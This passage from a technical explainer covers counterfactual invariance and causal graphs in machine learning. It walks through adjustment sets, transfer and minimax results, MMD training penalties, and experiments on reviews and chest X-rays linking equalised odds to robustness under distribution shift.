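In each row, the predictor meets the expected criterion almost exactly and misses the other two. The researchers generated the biases to match their graphs, so the experiment confirms the derivation but doesn't show which graph describes real lending or policing. Their theorem also shows that the criterion implies counterfactual fairness, but only under the assumption that no causal effects cancel exactly.

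### The general rule

Data often have arrows that neither of the two graphs contains. Fawkes and Evans give a rule for any graph, based on a standard idea from the estimation of causal effects. A set of variables S is a *valid adjustment set* for Z and f(X) if

$$P\big(f(X(z)) = y\big) = \sum_s P\big(f(X) = y \mid S=s, Z=z\big)\,P(S=s).$$

In other words, comparing cases with the same S and then averaging over S gives the true effect of setting Z. Fawkes and Evans prove that if f is counterfactually invariant, then f(X) is independent of Z given S for every valid adjustment set. Their proof takes one line:

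$$P(f(X) \mid s, z') = P(f(X(z')) \mid s, z') = P(f(X(z')) \mid s, z) = P(f(X(z)) \mid s, z) = P(f(X) \mid s, z).$$

The first and last equalities hold because the input observed under Z = z is X(z). The second holds because, among cases with the same S, the actual value of Z is independent of what the prediction would be if Z were set to a given value. The third follows from invariance. Unlike the original proof, this one does not construct X_Z^⊥, so it does not assume that Z is discrete.

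Valid adjustment sets can be read off a graph. The test comes from Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins (2012), in *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects*, and has two parts:

1. S contains no variable that lies after Z on a causal path from Z to f(X), and nothing downstream of such a variable.
2. S blocks every non-causal path between Z and f(X).

Applying the test to the two graphs recovers the theorem. In anti-causal data, S = {Y} passes because Y is not downstream of anything that Z affects and it blocks Z ← U → Y → X_Z^⊥ → f(X). In confounded causal-direction data, the collider at Y already blocks the non-causal paths, so the empty set passes and the independence is marginal. With selection, S must include R, because the dataset conditions on it, and Y, to block the path through R. If X_Y∧Z affects Y, then Y is downstream of a variable on the causal path Z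 → X_Y∧Z → f(X), so the first part of the test excludes Y, which is another way to see why the association must be purely spurious.

A conditional independence can also imply distributional counterfactual invariance. Quinzan and colleagues give graphical criteria under which it is sufficient for their version of this invariance.

### When the unaffected part is associated with Z

Both graphs assume that X_Z^⊥, the part of the input that Z does not affect, is connected with Z only through Y. Veitch and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their paper. The assumption fails whenever something influences both Z and X_Z^⊥.

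Product type could easily affect both a review's tone and the parts of its text that tone does not affect. Book reviews discuss plots and clothing reviews discuss fit, and changing a review's tone would not change the type of product it describes. A predictor that uses only the product type is therefore invariant to tone. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of book and clothing reviews, and that 80% of the book reviews are favourable but only 40% of the clothing reviews are. Then 67% of the favourable reviews are about books, compared with 25% of the unfavourable ones, so the predictor's output is associated with tone. Neither graph includes the path that produces this association, X_Z^⊥ ← U → Z, where U is product type and Z is tone.

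Invariance then no longer requires the signature, and a penalty based on it removes legitimate information. It could remove a lot if product type is one of the best predictors of votes. Veitch and colleagues describe their method as "overly conservative" in this situation. Under the adjustment rule, S = {U} is valid, so the analyst can compare favourable and unfavourable reviews of the same type of product and leave differences between types unpenalised. This requires a dataset that records product type.

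Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, relax the assumption by allowing an observed domain in their graph, such as the hospital that supplied an X-ray, to be associated with the features that cause the label. If it is, only the independences that also condition on the domain still hold.

They tested this on photographs of toys, where the task was to recognise the category and the lighting was the attribute to ignore. In training, lighting was strongly associated with category, and in the test set it was not. They had assigned the lighting according to the label, which gives the chain X_Z^⊥ → Y → Z and calls for conditioning on Y. The domains also contained different toys, so the correct independence conditions on both the label and the domain. The penalties gave the following accuracies on the test domain:

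| Penalty on dependence between the predictor's output and lighting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No conditioning | 72.7% |
| Given the domain | 76.2% |
| Given the label | 79.7% |
| Given the label and the domain | 85.4% |

On images of handwritten digits, where every domain drew its digits from the same distribution, conditioning on the domain as well as the label made little difference to accuracy (70.4% against 69.7%), as expected from the graph. Kaur and colleagues chose their training settings using validation data from the test distribution, so the accuracies are probably higher than an analyst would get without such data, but all the penalties had the same advantage.

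### Choosing the graph

Using the wrong graph can reduce accuracy by more than a few points. When Kaur and colleagues increased the weight on a penalty that wrongly failed to condition on the label, accuracy on the toy photographs fell below 40%, while with the correct penalty it hardly changed. They also prove that no single independence between prediction, label and attribute is right for every graph they consider. On their synthetic data, conditioning on the label worked better when the label caused the attribute or when selection linked the two, and not conditioning on it worked better under confounding.

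Data alone rarely settle which graph is right, because a statistical test can show whether Z and Y are associated but generally not whether the association comes from causation, confounding or selection. Knowing how people collected the data is often enough to decide. In a well-known dataset of sentence pairs, words such as "not" are associated with the label "contradiction" because annotators received the label first and wrote a sentence to fit it. In a dataset of satellite images, Kaur and colleagues treat the region as confounded with land use because ease of collection made some regions over-represented for certain labels.

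Even when the graph is right, an invariant predictor sometimes has little useful information. Makar and D'Amour mention heart conditions that look very different on an electrocardiogram in children and in adults. If Z is age, much of the evidence for the diagnosis lies in X_Y∧Z, which an invariant predictor can't use. The theorem still holds, but the analyst probably wouldn't want invariance to age.

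Drawing Z as a direct cause of Y creates a different difficulty. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), Z is the source of a clinical note and has arrows to both the note and the label. In one example, the task is to detect mentions of substance abuse, and one hospital site deliberately collected notes that contain them. The toolkit is designed to make f(X) independent of Z given Y. But if the label also affects the note, the graph contains the causal path Z → Y → X → f(X), and the adjustment rule forbids conditioning on Y. Strict invariance would then require the predictor to ignore even the sentences that record the substance abuse, since setting Z differently could have changed them too. Treating the site's collection policy as selection avoids this problem. The site then affects which notes enter the dataset but not what is true of the patient, and independence given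 Y follows from the theorem.

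## Expected loss when the confounding changes

Ignoring Z usually lowers accuracy on data like the training data. In the anti-causal example where Y and Z agree in 90% of cases, predicting Y from Z is right 90% of the time, while predicting it from the feature that Z does not affect is right only 80% of the time. An analyst might still choose the feature, because Y and Z may be associated differently where the predictor is used.

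An ordinary classifier would use Z and the feature together. The table includes its cross-entropy loss, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the true label. A classifier that always answers "50%" has a loss of 0.69.

| Agreement between Y and Z | Accuracy, guess from Z | Accuracy, stable feature | Loss, both (trained at 0.9) | Loss, stable feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
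| 0.9 | 90% | 80% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 80% | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 80% | 1.51 | 0.50 |

The classifier that uses both is the best possible one at 0.9. At 0.5, where Z carries no information about the label, it already does worse than always predicting 50%, because it still makes confident predictions based on Z.

### Causally compatible distributions

Veitch and colleagues call two distributions P and Q *causally compatible* if they follow the same causal graph, have the same distribution of Y, and differ only in the confounding or the selection:

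$$P=\int P(X,Y,Z\mid U=u,R=1)\,d\tilde P(u),\qquad Q=\int P(X,Y,Z\mid U=u,\tilde R=1)\,d\tilde Q(u).$$

The distribution of U (for example, the share of books) can change, and the sampling rule can change from R to R̃, but the process that turns opinions and sentiments into text stays the same.

In a clinical example from Tan and colleagues, a classifier identifies notes that record a discussion of a patient's goals for end-of-life care. Some training notes come from palliative care specialists and the rest from a random sample of emergency admissions. Later, the specialists begin to screen all patients, so fewer of their notes contain such discussions, while the other source opens a wing for intensive care planning and more of its notes do. A classifier that infers the source from the writing and relies on it will then overestimate the probability of a discussion in the specialists' notes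 and underestimate it in the others, because the relationship between source and label has changed.

The distribution of Y has to stay the same because a change in it affects the risk of any predictor, even if Y and Z are unrelated. If Y = 1 in 10% of cases instead of the 50% in the example above, the probability that Y = 1 given a positive value of the stable feature falls from 0.8 to 0.31.

### Why the best invariant predictor stays the best

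Let f* be the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest risk in the training distribution, under squared-error or cross-entropy loss. Veitch and colleagues prove that f* also has the lowest risk of any invariant predictor in every compatible target distribution, if one of these conditions holds:

- the data are anti-causal;
- the data are causal-direction with selection but no confounding, and the association is purely spurious;
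- the data are causal-direction with confounding but no selection, the association is purely spurious, and X_Z^⊥ has an additive effect on Y.

An analyst can therefore choose the best invariant predictor for a target without any data from that target. The theorem compares f* only with other invariant predictors, so a predictor that uses Z may still have lower expected loss in a particular target, as in the first row of the table.

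The anti-causal proof rests on Bayes' rule.

1. An invariant predictor is a function of X_Z^⊥, the part of the input that Z does not affect. Under either loss, the best such function in the training distribution is the conditional mean of Y given X_Z^⊥. The same holds in the target, so it is enough to show that the distribution of Y given X_Z^⊥ is the same in P and Q.
2. By Bayes' rule,
$$P(Y=y\mid X_Z^\perp=x)=\frac{P(X_Z^\perp=x\mid Y=y)\,P(Y=y)}{\sum_{y'}P(X_Z^\perp=x\mid Y=y')\,P(Y=y')}.$$
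3. P(Y) = Q(Y), by the definition of compatibility.
4. As in the signature theorem, Y blocks every path from X_Z^⊥ to U and to the sampling rule. Changing either of them leaves the distribution of X_Z^⊥ given Y as it was.
5. Everything on the right-hand side is therefore the same in P and Q, and so is the left-hand side.

Steps 3 and 4 also show that X_Z^⊥ and Y have the same joint distribution in P and Q. Each invariant predictor, not only the best one, therefore has the same risk in P as in Q. The argument is essentially the same for selection in causal-direction data, because Y also separates X_Z^⊥ from the sampling rule there.

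### Why confounded causal-direction data need additive effects

In confounded causal-direction data, Y is a collider between X_Z^⊥ and U, so step 4 fails. The distribution of a review's votes given its unaffected part can then depend on the mix of products.

Suppose half of all reviews contain a personal anecdote, regardless of product and tone. Book shoppers find a review helpful exactly when it has an anecdote, and sock shoppers exactly when it doesn't. If 80% of the training reviews are about books and the predictor's only input is whether a review has an anecdote, the best rule is to call reviews with anecdotes helpful and the rest unhelpful, which is right 80% of the time. In a target distribution where only 20% of the reviews are about books, the same rule is right only 20% of the time, even though it ignores tone. The two distributions are compatible because half of all reviews are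 helpful in both.

Veitch and colleagues rule out such interactions between U and X_Z^⊥ by assuming that

$$Y \leftarrow g(X_Z^\perp)+\tilde g(U)+\xi,\qquad \mathbb E[\xi\mid X_Z^\perp]=0.$$

Since U and X_Z^⊥ are independent in this graph, the conditional mean is

$$\mathbb E_P[Y\mid X_Z^\perp=x]=g(x)+\mathbb E_P[\tilde g(U)].$$

A new mix of products could change only the last term, which shifts all predictions by the same amount. Averaging both sides over x gives E_P[Y] = E[g(X_Z^⊥)] + E_P[g̃(U)]. Compatibility fixes the mean of Y, and changing U does not change the distribution of X_Z^⊥, so the last term is fixed too. The best invariant predictor is therefore the same in P and Q. Its risk under squared-error loss is also the same, since that risk equals the variance of Y minus the variance of g(X_Z^⊥).

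Additivity may be reasonable for a count of votes, if being about a book adds ten votes to any review. It is less plausible for a yes-or-no label. In the earlier example, where shoppers find a review helpful if it has substance or is about a book, substance determines the label for clothing reviews but has no effect on it for book reviews.

### The worst case

An analyst who knows only that the target is compatible with the training data may want the predictor with the lowest risk in the worst compatible distribution. This is the *minimax* predictor:

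$$f_{\text{minimax}}=\arg\min_f\ \max_{Q}\ R_Q(f),$$

where Q ranges over all distributions compatible with P. Veitch and colleagues prove that it coincides with f* if the conditions of their transfer theorem hold, the association is purely spurious, and the data have *overlap*, meaning that each value of Z occurs with at least two different labels.

The proof works by reversing the association between Z and Y. Suppose a predictor uses Z to beat f* in some distribution. It must do better than f* on some combinations of Z and Y, such as favourable reviews that are helpful. A sampling rule can select cases with the same Z and a different label, here the favourable reviews that are unhelpful. Overlap ensures that such cases exist. The resulting distribution is compatible with the original, and the predictor does worse than f* on it. In the table at the start of this section, using Z halves the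 loss at an agreement of 0.9 and triples it at 0.1.

If the association is not purely spurious, f* may not be minimax. Veitch and colleagues' counterexample is anti-causal data in which Y and Z are binary and

$$X=\mathrm{AND}(Y,Z).$$

For example, X could indicate a rash that appears in all children with a certain disease and in no one else, Y whether the patient has the disease, and Z whether the patient is a child. Then X(0) = 0 and X(1) = Y. Invariance therefore requires f(0) = f(1), so the only invariant predictors are constants, even though a patient with the rash certainly has the disease in every compatible distribution.

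If Y and Z are both balanced and agree with probability ρ, a constant prediction is right half the time. Diagnosing the disease exactly when there is a rash is right with probability (1 + ρ)/2, which is 95%, 75% and 55% when ρ is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Invariance here discards information that helps in every domain where the rash occurs. Robustness is therefore no reason to require invariance in this case, though an analyst might still want it for fairness.

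### Risk invariance and the unconfounded distribution

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, start from the risk itself and use no counterfactuals. They consider anti-causal data with binary Y and Z, and assume that Y affects the input only through a part X* that Z does not affect and that can be computed from X. This is the purely spurious case, with X* in the role of X_Z^⊥. If P_s is the training distribution, the possible targets form the family

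$$\mathcal P=\{P_s(X\mid X^*,Z)\,P_s(X^*\mid Y)\,P_s(Y)\,P_t(Z\mid Y)\},$$

where P_t(Z | Y) can be any conditional distribution. The members of the family differ in nothing else. A predictor is *risk-invariant* if its risk is the same in every member:

$$\mathcal F_{\text{rinv}}=\{f: R_{P}(f)=R_{P'}(f)\ \text{ for all } P,P'\in\mathcal P\}.$$

A constant predictor is risk-invariant, so the goal is to find the risk-invariant predictor with the lowest risk. Makar and colleagues find it using the *unconfounded distribution* P°, the member of the family in which Z has the same overall distribution as in training but is independent of Y. They prove that the best predictor under P° is an optimal risk-invariant predictor.

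1. Under P°, no path connects Y with Z except through the input, and Y affects the input only through X*. Once X* is known, the rest of the input says nothing more about Y, so the best predictor under P° is a function of X* alone.
2. The risk of any function of X* depends only on P(X* | Y) and P(Y), which all members of the family share. The best predictor under P° is therefore risk-invariant.
3. No predictor has lower risk under P°, so no risk-invariant predictor can have lower risk anywhere in the family.

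In the 90/80 example, P° is the distribution with an agreement of 0.5. Z does not help prediction there, so the best predictor uses only the stable feature, and it is also 80% accurate on every other distribution.

The result also gives a short proof that the optimal risk-invariant predictor is minimax over the family. Any other predictor has at least as high a risk under P°, so its worst-case risk is at least as high as the constant risk of the optimal risk-invariant predictor. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) proves a related result for the case where Y and Z are independent given X in the unconfounded distribution and the family meets a further condition. In that case, the predictor that is optimal for the unconfounded distribution has the lowest worst-case loss among predictors that are optimal for some member of the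 family.

Training data rarely come from P°, but analysts can imitate it by subsampling or weighting the cases, as long as the data contain every combination of Y and Z. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on such balanced data has the intended effect.

Their anti-causal task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was small or large, with red or blue noise at the top of the image as Z. Their causal-direction task was to predict the helpfulness of Amazon reviews, with artificial suffixes on common words as Z. In a third task, the colour of the noise in the digit images was OR(Y, Z), which entangles label and colour much as AND does. They tested each model on data without the association between Y and Z. The last column gives each model's lowest accuracy among the combinations of Y and Z.

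| Task and training data | Accuracy, training distribution | Accuracy, no association | Accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, confounded | 93.7% | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Digits, balanced | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Reviews, only Y balanced | 65.8% | 55.8% | 9.2% |
| Reviews, Y and Z balanced | 57.4% | 58.3% | 39.9% |
| Entangled digits, balanced | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% |

On the ordinary digits, balancing worked as Makar and colleagues' theorem predicts. Accuracy fell about seven points on the training distribution and rose sixteen on data without the association. On the reviews, balancing made accuracy almost constant, but not far above chance.

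Balancing works less well in the causal direction because it selects cases by their label, which is a collider in this setting. In the example of substance and books, half of the reviews in either tone have substance before balancing. Afterwards, 43% of favourable reviews and 60% of unfavourable ones do, so balancing has created an association between tone and substance. Among reviews without substance, 56% of the favourable ones and 38% of the unfavourable ones are helpful. The best predictor on the balanced data would therefore still use tone. Schrouff and colleagues prove more generally that a balanced dataset need not behave like data from a graph without the unwanted path.

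The entangled digits show the same failure in anti-causal data. Colour remained informative about the label after balancing, and the model learned to use it. The test images lacked this entanglement, so the model failed completely on one group. This test falls outside the family 𝒫, in which the process that produces the image from Y and Z never changes. When Schrouff and colleagues added a penalty on dependence between the prediction and Z given Y, accuracy on the worst group improved markedly.

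### Constant risk without counterfactual invariance

A predictor can have the same average loss in different populations (risk invariance) without making the same prediction for two versions of the same input (counterfactual invariance), and vice versa.

Suppose a text has two features that Z does not affect. Given the label, the features are independent, and each matches the label 80% of the time. A predictor uses the first feature if the tone is favourable and the second if it is unfavourable. It is right 80% of the time for every combination of tone and label, so its risk is constant across the family. But the two features disagree in 32% of cases, and in each of these a change of tone would reverse the prediction. The constant average does not help an applicant who received the wrong answer because of such a reversal.

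The rule about anecdotes is counterfactually invariant, since its predictions never change with tone, but its accuracy fell from 80% to 20% when the mix of products changed. This can't happen in anti-causal data, where every counterfactually invariant predictor has constant risk.

Makar and D'Amour see an advantage in the weaker requirement because it avoids the conceptually unclear question of what it would mean for the same patient to have been of another sex. An analyst who uses it must instead specify how the targets may differ from the training data, and those differences affect whether ignoring a variable is worthwhile. In simulations for *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026), one predictor used only a cause of the label and another also used a non-causal proxy. The ranking of the two predictors did not change when the distribution of the causes shifted, but leaving out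 the proxy could become the better choice when the proxy itself shifted.

### Equalised odds and chest X-rays

Makar and D'Amour connect constant risk with the fairness criteria, again for anti-causal data in which the association is purely spurious. They first prove that if f(X) is independent of Z given Y in the training data, then f is risk-invariant. Let R_zy be the average loss among cases with Z = z and Y = y, which is the same in every member of the family. The overall risk in a target is

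$$R_{P_t}(f)=\sum_y P(Y=y)\,\big[P_t(Z=0\mid Y=y)\,R_{0y}+P_t(Z=1\mid Y=y)\,R_{1y}\big].$$

If predictions are independent of Z given Y, then R_0y = R_1y for each label. The bracket is then an average of two equal numbers, so changing the weights does not change its value. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) gives the same result and adds that the distribution of Y given f(X) does not change either, so examples with a score of 0.7 would have the same distribution of Y in every target.

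Conversely, Makar and D'Amour prove that the optimal risk-invariant predictor satisfies this conditional independence, because Y separates X* from Z in the graph. They also prove that this predictor violates demographic parity wherever Y and Z are associated, provided its average prediction depends on Y. The stable feature in the 90/80 example violates demographic parity for this reason.

These results give analysts who care about performance under shifts a reason to adopt equalised odds that does not depend on fairness. Equalised odds generally lowers accuracy on the training distribution, but the best predictor with constant risk satisfies it. Anthis and Veitch similarly show that, under plausible conditions, the counterfactually fair predictor is the most accurate one in an unbiased target distribution.

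To test the theory, Makar and D'Amour trained models to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as Z. They used 21,232 studies from the CheXpert dataset, in which each patient either had pneumonia or had no abnormal findings. By removing many healthy women, they made 90% of the pneumonia patients female and 90% of the healthy patients male. They then tested the models on six distributions in which this figure ranged from 10% to 95%, while the share of patients with pneumonia stayed the same. They compared an ordinary neural network with three networks that had penalties:

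- **The ordinary network** did best on the training distribution, but its performance fell quickly as the association weakened and then reversed.
- **A marginal penalty**, which pushes towards demographic parity, made the network depend on sex in the opposite direction, which offset the difference in prevalence.
- **A conditional penalty**, which pushes towards equalised odds, reduced the dependence on sex without removing it.
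- **A marginal penalty on weighted data**, which imitates P°, performed worse than the ordinary network on the training distribution but best on the distributions least like it.

The researchers measured robustness by the difference between a model's highest and lowest loss across the six distributions. Models with smaller violations of equalised odds had smaller differences, as the theory predicts. Smaller violations of demographic parity were not associated with smaller differences. The model trained with the unweighted marginal penalty came closer to demographic parity than the one trained with the weighted penalty, but it was less robust.

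In theory, the conditional penalty should have worked as well as the weighted one. Makar and D'Amour attribute its weaker results to the small number of cases available to estimate it. Training used batches of 64 images, and an average batch would contain about 19 pneumonia patients, only two of them men, so comparing men and women with pneumonia within a batch is very noisy. The experiment supports the link between equalised odds and constant risk, but it covers only one dataset, and the researchers created the shifts by sampling, so they knew that the targets belonged to the family.

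### When the target is partly known

The minimax argument assumes that the analyst knows nothing more about the target. If the analyst knew that Y and Z agreed in only 10% of cases there, guessing the opposite of Z would be right 90% of the time, ten points better than the stable feature. Z is unhelpful for prediction only when the agreement rate is near 50%.

Sun, Murphy and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, exploit this with unlabelled inputs from the target. They train a model to predict Y and Z together, estimate how common each combination is in the target, and adjust the model's output:

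$$p_t(y,z\mid x)\ \propto\ \frac{p_s(y,z\mid x)}{p_s(y,z)}\;p_t(y,z).$$

Summing over z gives the probability of each label. On coloured digits and on chest X-rays with sex as Z, invariant models performed almost the same across 21 target distributions. The adapted models matched them where Y and Z were unassociated and outperformed them as the association grew stronger in either direction.

The advantage was less consistent on standard benchmarks. On images of birds against land and water backgrounds, the adapted model's average accuracy was 95.2%, compared with 93.5% for a model trained on balanced data and 93.2% for ordinary training. On online comments, the adapted model reached 85.0% and ordinary training reached 88.0%. Ordinary training did better there because its model specialised in the most common combination of label and group, which was even more common in the target data than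 in the training data.

Like the family 𝒫, the method requires the distribution of inputs given Y and Z to stay the same. It also deliberately makes predictions depend on Z. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unacceptable or even forbidden when Z is an attribute such as sex, however much it improves accuracy.

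## The maximum mean discrepancy penalty and the first tests on text, 2021

If Z is binary, f(X) is independent of Z exactly when predictions for favourable reviews have the same distribution as predictions for unfavourable ones. A training penalty has to measure any difference between these distributions from only a sample of reviews. Veitch and colleagues chose the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which statisticians had developed to test whether two samples come from the same distribution.

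### Measuring the distance between two sets of predictions

Comparing the average prediction in each group would miss some differences. If every favourable review gets a probability of 0.5, while half of the unfavourable ones get 0.1 and the other half 0.9, the averages match but the predictions still depend on tone. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, therefore compare the averages of many functions of the data and take the largest difference:

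$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\big(\mathbb E_{a\sim P}[g(a)]-\mathbb E_{b\sim Q}[g(b)]\big).$$

The class 𝒢 must be rich enough to detect any difference, but restricted enough that a moderate sample gives a good estimate. They build it from a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two points are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(a,b)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert a-b\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

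which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The *bandwidth* σ sets how quickly it falls. With a kernel, the search over functions reduces to three averages:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb E[k(a,a')]+\mathbb E[k(b,b')]-2\,\mathbb E[k(a,b)].$$

Here a and a′ are independent draws from P, and b and b′ are independent draws from Q. The formula adds the average similarity within each distribution and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. With a Gaussian kernel, the result is zero only if P and Q are the same. Some other kernels can give zero for different distributions, as a polynomial kernel of degree two does when they have the same mean and variance.

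Given m points from P and n from Q, an unbiased estimate replaces the expectations with averages over pairs:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}{}^2=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(a_i,a_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(b_i,b_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(a_i,b_j).$$

If σ = 1 and the first group has scores 0 and 1 while the second has 2 and 3, the similarity within each group is e^(−1/2) = 0.61. The four pairs between the groups have similarities of 0.14, 0.01, 0.61 and 0.14, which average 0.22. The estimate is 0.61 + 0.61 − 2 × 0.22 = 0.77. The last column of the table gives an alternative estimate, which also pairs each point with itself.

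| First group | Second group | Unbiased estimate | Estimate with self-pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 0.77 | 1.16 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | −0.39 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 0, 3 | −0.12 | 0.57 |

The estimate with self-pairs is never negative, but it is too high on average. The unbiased estimate can be negative, and two points per group are far too few to make it reliable. In the third row, the groups have the same mean and differ only in spread, and the estimate with self-pairs detects this difference.

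The bandwidth affects how well MMD detects such differences. *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) describes a common rule that sets σ to the median distance between points. Veitch and colleagues fixed the bandwidth at 10 and applied the kernel to the logarithms of the predicted probabilities. Even a probability of 0.01 has a logarithm of only −4.6, so if their bandwidth is σ in the formula above, most pairs of predictions count as very similar. The squared MMD is then close to the squared difference between the group means, divided by σ², so the penalty mostly equalises the means. With σ = 10, the estimate with self-pairs is 0.04 for the first row of the table and only 0.0003 for the third.

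### The two penalties and one step of training

For binary Y and Z, the two penalties are

$$\text{marginal}=\mathrm{MMD}\big(P(f(X)\mid Z=0),\,P(f(X)\mid Z=1)\big),$$

$$\text{conditional}=\sum_{y\in\{0,1\}}\mathrm{MMD}\big(P(f(X)\mid Z=0,Y=y),\,P(f(X)\mid Z=1,Y=y)\big).$$

The marginal penalty is zero when f(X) is independent of Z, and the conditional penalty is zero when they are independent given Y. If Z has more than two values, the analyst can add up the MMD for every pair of values, as Kaur and colleagues do. Training minimises

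$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\cdot\text{penalty},$$

where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss. The causal graph determines which penalty to use: marginal for confounded causal-direction data, conditional for anti-causal data and for purely spurious selection.

Neural networks learn from small random batches of data, and each batch gives a separate estimate of the penalty. With the batch size of 1,024 that Veitch and colleagues used, one training step goes as follows.

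1. The network reads 1,024 reviews and outputs a probability for each label. The program computes the average cross-entropy.
2. For the marginal penalty, the program splits the predictions by Z, which gives about 512 in each group if tone is balanced. For the conditional penalty, it also splits them by Y. If Y and Z are balanced and agree in 30% of cases, each label has about 154 reviews with one tone and 358 with the other.
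3. The program estimates the MMD between the groups, multiplies the penalty by λ and adds it to the cross-entropy.
4. Backpropagation works out how a small change in each of the network's weights would affect this total. The program then adjusts the weights to reduce it.

The penalty compares groups of different reviews rather than two versions of the same review, so training needs no edited text. Training does require each review's value of Z, but the finished predictor takes only the text. The conditional penalty needs more examples in each batch, and Makar and colleagues suspect that its estimates are unstable at standard batch sizes.

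Veitch and colleagues note that any technique that enforces the right independence could in principle replace MMD. An adversarial alternative trains a second network to predict Z from the first network's output, while training the first to make those predictions fail. If the second network also receives Y, the training targets independence given Y.

The technique used to enforce independence can matter as much as the choice between marginal and conditional independence. Kaur and colleagues tested both kinds of independence on photographs of water birds and land birds on water and land backgrounds. The dataset's creators chose each background based on the type of bird, so according to the graph, the penalty should condition on the label. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 66.0% without a penalty, 68.1% with marginal MMD and 77.0% with conditional MMD, and the theory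 predicts this advantage for conditional MMD. But the adversarial versions reversed the order, with 78.5% for the marginal one and 69.9% for the conditional one.

### An artificial confounder with exact counterfactuals

In 2021, Veitch and colleagues experimented with BERT, a pretrained language model that was then a standard starting point for text classifiers. They fine-tuned it, or continued its training, on each labelled task. They trained many versions, each with one of the two penalties and a value of λ from 0 to 128.

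In the first experiment, the researchers invented a confounder whose counterfactuals they could construct exactly. They took 100,000 Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, kept the first twenty tokens (words or pieces of words) of each, and set Y = 1 for four or five stars. They assigned each review a value of Z at random, with equal odds, and added a meaningless suffix to very common words, so "the" became "thexxxxx" or "theyyyyy" depending on Z. They then selected reviews so that Y and Z agreed in only 30% of cases, which left 13,315 for training. Customers write a review to explain their rating, so these data are anti-causal and call for the conditional penalty.

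Swapping all the suffixes in a review produces its true counterfactual, because the coin affected nothing else. The swap changed the predicted label for 1.4% of reviews with the conditional penalty and 2.8% with the best marginal penalty. The conditional penalty reduced these changes with little effect on accuracy in the training distribution. The marginal penalty had to be strong to make the model insensitive to the suffixes, and accuracy was then very low.

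This is good evidence that enforcing the right independence can bring a predictor close to invariance for individual reviews. However, the confounder is unusually easy to ignore, because the suffixes mean nothing, appear on only a few words and have no connection with the rest of the text.

### Tone in real reviews

The researchers used sentiment as a natural confounder Z, counting one or two stars as unfavourable and four or five as favourable. The anti-causal task was to predict whether the product had a "Clothing" tag, with 157,616 training reviews. The causal-direction task was to predict whether shoppers found the review helpful, with 58,393 training reviews. In both tasks, Y and Z were balanced and agreed in 30% of cases.

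For the anti-causal task, they created this association by choosing a suitable random subset of reviews. For the causal-direction task, they set a separate threshold for each tone, so favourable and unfavourable reviews needed different numbers of votes to count as helpful. This makes tone influence the label directly instead of sharing a common cause with it. The label is still a collider between tone and the part of the text that tone does not affect, so the marginal signature should hold. But the researchers also randomly dropped some reviews with no votes, which is a form of selection, and their theorem does not cover causal-direction data with both confounding and selection. The dataset therefore fits the intended graph only approximately.

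The test for each model replaced every listed favourable adjective with a random one from a list of unfavourable adjectives, and vice versa. In both tasks, the penalty that matched the causal graph reduced the resulting change in predicted probabilities. On the anti-causal data, the marginal penalty increased that change.

They then measured accuracy on test sets in which Y and Z agreed more or less often than in training. The accuracy of models without a penalty fell steeply as agreement rose from 30%. In the causal-direction task, these models did worse than chance when agreement reached 80%. Models trained with a suitably strong matching penalty were somewhat less accurate at 30%, where tone still helps, but their accuracy fell less at other levels of agreement.

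The transfer theorem predicts this result for the anti-causal task. The result goes beyond the theorem in the causal-direction task, because a yes-or-no verdict is unlikely to meet the additivity condition. The penalty still helped there, so the condition may be stricter than necessary in practice, at least for moderate shifts.

### Why the wrong penalty increased sensitivity

On anti-causal data, the marginal penalty counts against a predictor that ignores Z, and training can reduce the penalty by making predictions depend on Z. In the clothing task, suppose that whether a review mentions sleeves matches its clothing tag 90% of the time, whatever the review's tone. Because 30% of favourable reviews and 70% of unfavourable ones have the clothing tag, a predictor that uses only this feature answers "clothing" for 34% of favourable reviews and 66% of unfavourable ones.

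A predictor could close the gap by changing some answers to "clothing" when the tone is favourable and to "not clothing" when it is unfavourable. To bring both rates to 50%, it would have to let tone decide the answer for 24% of reviews, and its accuracy would fall from 90% to about 75%. An adjective swap would then change many predictions that it did not change before.

Ordinary training uses tone in the opposite direction, because an unfavourable tone makes the tag more likely in these data. A weak marginal penalty could therefore bring the model closer to invariance by cancelling some of that dependence, while a strong one would reverse it. Veitch and colleagues do not report which way the predictions moved, so reversal is only a likely explanation. Makar and D'Amour's X-ray experiment supports it, since the marginal penalty there reversed the network's dependence on sex.

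### What adjective swaps can test

Sentiment affects more of a review than its adjectives, so a predictor could pass the adjective test and still depend heavily on sentiment through other clues, such as a mention of blisters or a refund.

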